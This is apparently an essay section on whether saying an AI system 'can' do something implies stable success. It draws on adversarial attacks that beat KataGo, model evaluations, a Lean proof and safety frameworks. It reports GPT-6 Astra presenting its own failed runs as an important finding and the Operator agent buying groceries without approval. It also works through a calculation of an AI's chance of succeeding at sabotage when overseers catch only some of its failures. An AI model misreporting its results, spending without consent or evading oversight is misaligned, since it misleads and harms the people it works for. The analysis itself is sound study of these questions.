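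Training can remove much of the weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovers 75% to 100% of the performance models lose when information arrives in pieces. On tasks that involve giving commands to other software, five models scored between 28% and 45% in conversation before the training and between 66% and 89% after it. Only the smallest model became noticeably worse at handling complete instructions. The large gains suggest that the models already had most of what they needed for the tasks but did not habitually revise their answers.

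### Beating KataGo

None of these tests involved anyone trying to make the models fail. The best-known test that did comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

KataGo is a free Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself. Before each move, it looks ahead at possible continuations, and programmers measure the amount of search in *visits*. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

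Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It learned in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It could get the output of KataGo's network for any position, but had no access to the network's internals. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

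Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo was behind at that point under the scoring rules in use. Many Go players would find this unconvincing because it depends on an unusual way of counting the score, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and trained a new adversary.

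The new adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) against the modified KataGo with 4,096 visits, and it still won 72% of games against the ordinary version with ten million visits.

The adversary is bad at Go in general and loses even to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single rating can describe these results. On the scale used for chess and Go ratings, winning 95.7% of games against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 540 points. If that lead carried over to other opponents, the adversary would easily beat every professional.

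Human Go experts have also learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games and now consistently beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs without help from a computer.

### Attempts to defend it

In response, KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training. The retrained program beat the original adversary every time, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries that beat the retrained program (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*).

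They also tried a longer arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to get past the new defence. KataGo usually learned to beat every adversary it had met, but not the next one. The table gives the results of the main attacks. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so it played at a superhuman level in every row.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
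|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | first ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original (2022) | first ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained (December 2023) | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained (December 2023) | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Retrained further (May 2024) | larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

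In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. All the other attacks in the table use rings that differ slightly in size and in the stones inside them. Human players barely notice these differences, but each one was new to KataGo.

With heavy search, the defences cut the adversary's share of wins to around half. But the separately trained adversary still needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the version it beat. Tseng and colleagues also built a strong Go program with a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect that the problem lies in learning from self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn about positions that neither side would aim for.

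### Did KataGo have superhuman skill?

One answer is that KataGo was superhuman all along, and the adversary only found unfair conditions. KataGo still wins just as reliably against people who play in the usual way. Similarly, finding a weakness in a chess champion's favourite opening doesn't show that she was never good.

But nothing outside the game interfered with KataGo's play. A ring is a legal arrangement of stones, and judging whether a group is in danger is a basic part of Go. More search should correct a slip, yet the adversary usually won even when KataGo examined ten million continuations. These failures count against KataGo under the test for fair conditions, because it lacks knowledge about Go that many amateurs have.

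It is hard to argue that KataGo never had superhuman skill, given its strength against professionals. It could not play so well by chance or by memorising games, since nearly every game soon reaches a new position.

Claims about KataGo's skill are more accurate when they are limited to particular opponents. KataGo plays better than any human in ordinary games, and the attacks don't change that. But the broader claim that it can beat any human was false even before anyone discovered the ring strategy, although all the evidence at the time supported it. A modal success rate has the same problem, because players who aim for rings are such a tiny share of possible opponents that they hardly lower it. Once the strategy is public, though, anyone with enough patience can become such a player. If there is money on the game, the possible opponents who know about rings matter far out of proportion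 to their number.

### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Systems that look equal can also perform differently on a new kind of task, even without an opponent. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) compared them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

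Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round in October with 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders had a list of requirements for each task. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of them on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that the work on every task would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

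The failures often involved judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, produced a cluttered chart where a human designer produced a simple one. The models did better on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis.

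Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes sense for tracking progress, but it biases the average score downward. The set of tasks is also small. If November's set was about the same size, two tasks that Fable 5.2 did well and Astra failed almost completely could account for the whole 17-point gap.

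Other work ranks the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite being weak at software engineering. Epoch's index had already shown similar unevenness. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Astra led only because of subjects such as mathematics, where it scored 170. On software engineering, it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167.

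Part of the gap reflects generality rather than robustness, because designing a chart is a different task from solving a mathematics problem. But as with the 50 image-recognition networks, two systems that tie on one set of tests may perform differently on the next. Here the systems also had different makers, data and training.

### How people do under the same changes

A natural reply to these results is that people are brittle too. They misread questions, get stuck on their first answer and do badly in unfamiliar surroundings. If we don't conclude from these failures that people lack ability, it seems unfair to conclude that machines do. Judging this reply requires studies that test people and models under the same changes.

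In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues tested logical reasoning by changing what a problem was about while keeping its logical form the same. For example, "All roses are plants, and some plants fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" is invalid, but many people accept it because they believe the conclusion. Few accept the same argument when it uses invented words. The models were also more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. A change of content that should make no difference can therefore mislead both people and models, and a model that fails in this way may be no worse at reasoning than people are.

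Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and three GPT models puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" They then repeated them with a made-up alphabet in which some letters had changed places. People still did well, but the models did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, not with the analogies themselves. When they let GPT-4 write and run small programs to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not need this help.

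Evidence of how people do on the other tests is patchy. Laban and colleagues did not give their divided instructions to people, so there is no human score to compare with the 39% loss. People would surely make some of the same mistakes, but most would probably wait to hear how many snowballs Jay needs before working out how long he will take.

Amateur Go players can handle the ring positions that defeat KataGo, and according to Tseng and colleagues, a novice who doesn't know how to defend against them can learn from a simple explanation. KataGo still lost to slightly different rings after training on many examples. Language models, unlike KataGo, can take advice in words, but it doesn't always help. When Laban and colleagues warned models that the user would probably reveal the task bit by bit, the models' scores rose by about 1%.

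## The argument that stability is part of having a capability

Before 2022, anyone who said that KataGo could beat any human at Go was making a forecast about games that nobody had played yet. The ring strategy proved the forecast wrong, and it seems natural to say that it proved the statement wrong too. That thought can be turned into an argument:

1. To say that a system can do something is to tell others what to expect of it in new cases.
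2. One achievement doesn't support that expectation, but success across conditions does.
3. What a statement leads others to expect is part of what it says.

So anyone who says that a system can do something is saying, in part, that its success is stable.

Suppose a supplier tells the manager of a clinic that a program can read handwritten prescriptions. She plans to use it on new prescriptions, with different doctors' handwriting and a dirty scanner, so she doesn't much care which ones it read last week. If it misreads most of the new ones, she will say that the supplier told her something false, even if the program had read one correctly before.

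The argument depends mostly on the claim about meaning. Without that claim, it would show only that people want stability and should check for it before they rely on a system, and nobody disputes that. The argument also doesn't determine how much stability a capability needs, so it can support both the requirement view and the degree view.

### Three definitions from 2026

Some machine-learning researchers include stability in their definitions of capability. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) require a model's average score to stay well above a baseline when the wording changes slightly. An average alone could hide the fact that a model answers every question in one phrasing and none in another.

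How demanding the stability requirement is depends on the baseline. In one experiment, researchers took a pattern of internal activity linked to step-by-step reasoning from a larger model and added it to a smaller one. The smaller model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 8.0% to 20.1%, a big improvement, but it still got about four in five wrong. The researchers describe the method as amplifying a *latent* capability, meaning one that prompting or steering can bring out without further training. So they too need a word for something a model has before it shows it stably.

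In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) judge capability by a model's chance of solving a particular problem. If the chance is below about 2.3%, they count the problem as out of reach. (A model that fails 128 times in a row probably has a success rate below 3/128.) If it is at least 12.5%, or one success in eight attempts on average, they say the model has a stable capability and isn't just making lucky guesses. That is a generous use of "stable", since a model with a 12.5% success rate fails all eight attempts about a third of the time (0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34). Random guessing would also qualify on a test with four options per question, because it succeeds 25% of the time. Their own problems are open-ended algebra, where guessing rarely works.

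The same paper also contains a better reason to connect capability with stability. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps, and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It gets all five right in only 0.24% of attempts (0.3⁵), so the problem is out of reach. If training raises each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time and passes the bar, although it hasn't learned any new kind of step. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success rates on these longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. A model that does each step unreliably may therefore be unable to do the whole task.

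*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* requires a stable pattern in failures as well as successes. One wrong answer on a mathematics problem doesn't show that a model is weak at mathematics, because the error may come from ambiguous wording or faulty marking. Yet the paper measures its main improvement by *pass@128*, which gives a model full credit for a problem it solves only once in 128 attempts. By this measure, scores on two years' exams from a hard mathematics competition rose to 26.67%, from 6.67% on one and 0% on the other.

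These definitions show that some researchers find it useful to require stability, though they set the requirement low or relax it when they look for early signs of progress. The definitions can't prove that capability includes stability, because researchers can define a technical term however suits their work. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, define capability and reliability as separate things.

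### When one success is enough

Sometimes a system needs to succeed only once. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

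The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day because the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the files compile without errors, the theorem they prove is exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further checks on computers at the University of Waterloo and links to the scripts so anyone can repeat them.

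None of this depends on how often Claude finds such proofs. The theorem would still be true if Claude had failed a thousand times beforehand and failed every time from now on. Only the check has to be repeatable, and dozens of people have repeated it.

A defender of the argument can reply that these mathematicians are relying on an achievement, not on a claim about what Claude can do. "Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis" fully reports that achievement. Like an Olympic title, it records something that happened. "Claude can settle famous open problems" is a forecast, and one proof would be weak evidence for it. This reply works, though it means that the argument applies only to forecasts, which were what the clinic's manager cared about anyway.

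Some forecasts, though, are about a single success. A research institute considering paying for a month of computing time wants to know whether a model will find a certain kind of proof at least once. Suppose the model has a 1% chance on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With 300 attempts and a program to check them, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The model, the checker and the budget together make a fairly dependable system, even though the model almost always fails on a single attempt. Someone who tells the institute that the model can find such proofs is still telling it what to expect, but not that most attempts will work.

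The number of attempts allowed has to be practical. With unlimited attempts, even UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks word fragments at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, would eventually write any proof. Its chance of producing a given proof of 100 fragments is about one in 10⁴⁷⁰ per attempt.

### Dangerous capabilities

A safety assessor may need to find rare successes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", which describe the minimum a model must be able to do to cause severe harm in a certain way if nobody takes precautions. To see how close a model is to such a level, testers try to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", which means connecting the model to suitable software and giving it plenty of computing power. The framework warns that outsiders may try much harder to bring out a capability than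 the company does in its own risk assessment, so the tests have to be conservative. It also sets alert thresholds to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

A buyer would want to test the model in ordinary conditions and look at its average performance, while Google DeepMind's testers want to know how far the model could get with help.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra show that whether a capability claim implies stability depends on its wording. In August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A company can say this without having shown that the model has the capabilities, and it can be reason enough to take precautions. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* went further, stating that Astra, with the right tools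 and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. This claim implies some robustness because it covers many different targets.

A failed test is also weak evidence that a model is safe. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's safety rules as treating any one-time attempt to bring out a capability as a lower bound, presumably because someone with better methods could get more out of the same model. (OpenAI was revising these rules in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

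How dangerous a rare success is depends on how much trouble the failures cause the user. Someone who wants to break into a computer can often test an attack on a copy of the software and see immediately whether it works. If a model produces a working attack once in 1,000 attempts, a patient attacker only needs to run the model a few thousand times. But a person with no training in chemistry who has 1,000 recipes for a poison, of which one works, can't easily tell which one it is, and if he could, he would need the model less.

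Failures can also give the culprit away. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discusses AI systems that might sabotage the company or government that uses them. It recommends that developers make the case for safety partly by showing that their models "lack the ability" to carry out irreversible sabotage, which would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. Suppose that a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and that its overseers catch half of the failures and shut it down. Its chance of ever succeeding is then

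0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. If the overseers never caught a failure, the model would succeed sooner or later. The same success rate per attempt is therefore much more dangerous under poor supervision.

Some of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy require sustained performance. One applies if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Another covers models that could do the work of the few specialists who know how to develop new biological or chemical weapons, from design through to use. A model that occasionally did this work well but usually failed could not replace either group.

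So dangerous capabilities don't refute the claim that "it can do X" tells people what to expect. But people may be expecting just one success in many attempts, and those who most need to know about it may be the ones who don't want X to happen at all.

### How much one success proves

Anyone can get lucky once, but some successes are very hard to achieve by luck, which weakens the argument's claim about evidence. We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to see how much difference this makes.

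Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that a system is capable of solving a certain kind of problem, and that a capable system would solve half of them. We give it one question with four possible answers, and it picks the right one. An incapable system would do this by guessing 25% of the time. The chance that the system is capable is now

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.25) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. One right answer has barely changed anything. If the system really is capable, it will typically take around fifty such questions to raise our belief to 95%, because half of its answers will be wrong and each wrong answer lowers our belief again.

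Now suppose the task is to write a long proof, which an incapable system would get right by luck once in a billion attempts. After one success, the chance that the system is capable is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.000000001) ≈ 0.9999998

This leaves about one chance in five million that it was luck, so a single achievement has taken us from strong doubt to near certainty that the system is capable. Since we assumed that a capable system succeeds half the time, we should now expect about a 50% chance of success on the next problem, and so one achievement does seem to support a forecast.

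But that 50% came from our assumptions rather than from the proof, because we allowed for only two kinds of system, one that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds once in a billion attempts. Suppose we also allow for a system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. It does a million times better than chance, but nobody could count on it. Suppose too that the developer made 1,000 attempts and tells us only that at least one worked.

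| Success rate per attempt | Belief before | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 1% | almost 100% | 15% |
| One in 1,000 | 9% | 63% | 85% |
| One in a billion | 90% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

We can still rule out luck, but the system probably has a success rate of one in 1,000. The chance that its next attempt succeeds is only about 7.5%, averaged over the three possibilities. If the developer's only attempt had succeeded, we would be about 98% sure that the system succeeds half the time. The proof would be the same in both cases, and just as hard to produce by luck. To predict the next result, we also need to know about the failures, which announcements of a success often leave out.

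A long proof in Lean is weaker evidence of stability than the tightrope walk across Niagara Falls, though one might object that both consist of many successes. One of the checks that Rubinstein reports went through 1,484,729 separate items on which the theorems depend, some of them from Lean's existing library of mathematics, and found no errors. But unlike a tightrope walker, someone writing a proof in Lean can discard a faulty step when Lean rejects it and try another. The finished files contain the steps that passed, and they don't record how many others failed.

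Even when a system succeeds on its first attempt, we learn little about how it would do under other conditions. It might solve half of its problems when an expert suggests the approach and none without that help. Since Alpöge and Claude worked together on the Riemann hypothesis, we can't infer from the proof alone what either could have done without the other.

The argument is right that success across conditions is better evidence, but that success supports predictions only for conditions like those tested, as KataGo's defeats showed.

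### Expectations that are not part of the meaning

A statement can lead people to expect something, and be useful mainly for that reason, without saying it. For example, a guest who is told "There's milk in the fridge" will expect that she can put some in her tea. If the milk is sour, she may be annoyed, but the statement was still true. So what a statement leads people to expect is not always part of what it says.

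It might still be true of statements about capabilities, but there is another way to explain why those statements raise expectations. When a doctor says that a child has measles, the parents expect a rash. But measles is the infection and the rash is one of its effects, so an infected child with no spots yet already has measles. Similarly, a capability could be whatever inside a system produces success, and stable success could be its usual effect. The new dispositionalists thought of the gymnast on the rocking boat in roughly this way.

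The philosopher Paul Grice suggested a test for whether a statement merely suggests something or actually says it, which is whether the speaker can deny it without contradiction. "There's milk in the fridge, but it's sour" makes sense because the first half only suggests that the milk is drinkable, while "He's a bachelor, but his wife is away" is a contradiction. "The program can read handwriting, but don't rely on it" seems closer to the milk example, so "can" may only suggest reliability.

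This supports the separate-property view. Rabanser and colleagues write that "A highly capable system can be unreliable", and most readers will see nothing odd in the sentence. The idea comes from engineering, where capability and reliability are commonly treated separately. According to their survey of safety standards, US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. A prototype that has flown once across a field can fly, but showing that it should carry passengers takes a very different kind of evidence.

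One of the incidents they discuss fits this view well. A newspaper columnist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery, and it spent $31.43 on groceries without asking for his approval. It would be strange to say that Operator lacked the ability to buy groceries, when the problem was that it bought them too readily.

Distinguishing capability from stability can also help people find the right repair. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* describes a model whose score on a hard reasoning benchmark fell by almost half, to about 25%, after further training. The model often gave the right answer but then carried on writing, because a mistake in the training set-up had removed the signal for when to stop. When the researchers restored that signal, the score rose to 66% with the same training data. Anyone who had equated the ability to reason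 with stable success on the benchmark would have looked for the fault in the model's reasoning.

### Can a system be capable and unreliable?

Defenders of the requirement view can use Grice's test too. "The program can read handwriting, but it gets nearly every word wrong" sounds like a contradiction. Rabanser and colleagues mention another incident, in which New York City launched a chatbot in 2024 to advise businesses, and ten journalists who asked it the same question got different wrong answers. Few people would say that the chatbot was able to give legal advice, but only unreliably.

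So there are some failures that a speaker can't simply add after "but", which suggests that some success is part of what "can" means, though the amount varies. "This model can settle famous conjectures, but it fails at most of those it tries" sounds fine, and so does saying that Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds but almost never did. If the context sets the threshold, as Jaster proposes, the threshold can be very low when the feat is hard enough.

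Context also lets the requirement view explain the phrase "capable but unreliable". Lasse is tall for his kindergarten but not at the window sill, and a system can likewise meet the threshold for a demonstration but not the one for a hospital. Someone who calls the system capable but unreliable may have both thresholds in mind.

The separate-property view also faces a difficulty in how its defenders measure capability. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes. But accuracy is already a success rate. An agent that completed each task in only one of 100 runs would have an accuracy of about 1%, and nobody using this measure would call it highly capable. They are therefore separating reliability from success in standard conditions, which already includes some stability. To measure capability without any stability, they would have to take the best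 result from any number of attempts, and UNIFORM would then be as capable as anything else.

On the degree view, by contrast, stability and accuracy may both be parts of how capable a system is. "Capable but unreliable" can sound natural even if this is true, just as "It's a good restaurant, but the service is slow" isn't a contradiction, although service is part of how good a restaurant is. Nor would it be ruled out if measurements of stability and accuracy were independent, since the length and width of a field can vary independently and both determine its area.

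It doesn't follow that we should combine accuracy and stability into a single score. A buyer choosing between two systems has to weigh accuracy against stability and may want a single ranking, but an engineer repairing one of the systems needs to know whether the problem is accuracy or stability, which a single score would hide. The degree view is a reasonable way to use the word "capable", but this argument doesn't show that it is the only one.

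### Which premises survive

People can learn what to expect from the statement "it can do X" when it is a forecast, but not when it only reports an achievement. Even a forecast may be only that the system will do X at least once within a certain budget.

The claim about evidence still holds if we expect repeated success. One achievement can sometimes rule out luck almost completely, but we can't know how often a system will succeed without also counting its failures, or how it will do in changed conditions without testing it in them.

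The premise that what people expect from a statement is part of what it says is not true in general. A weaker version is plausible, in which the statement implies only as much success as the speaker couldn't go on to deny without contradiction. Together with the other two premises, it supports the modest conclusion that saying a system can do something means that it would succeed often enough for the purpose, and not by luck, in the conditions the speaker has stated or can take for granted.

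If the clinic's program misreads most ordinary prescriptions, the supplier told the manager something false, since they were both talking about ordinary prescriptions. If it reads those well and fails only when the scanner glass is dirty, whether the supplier's statement was false depends on whether dirty scanners are normal in clinics, which they are, as a supplier who has visited one probably knows.
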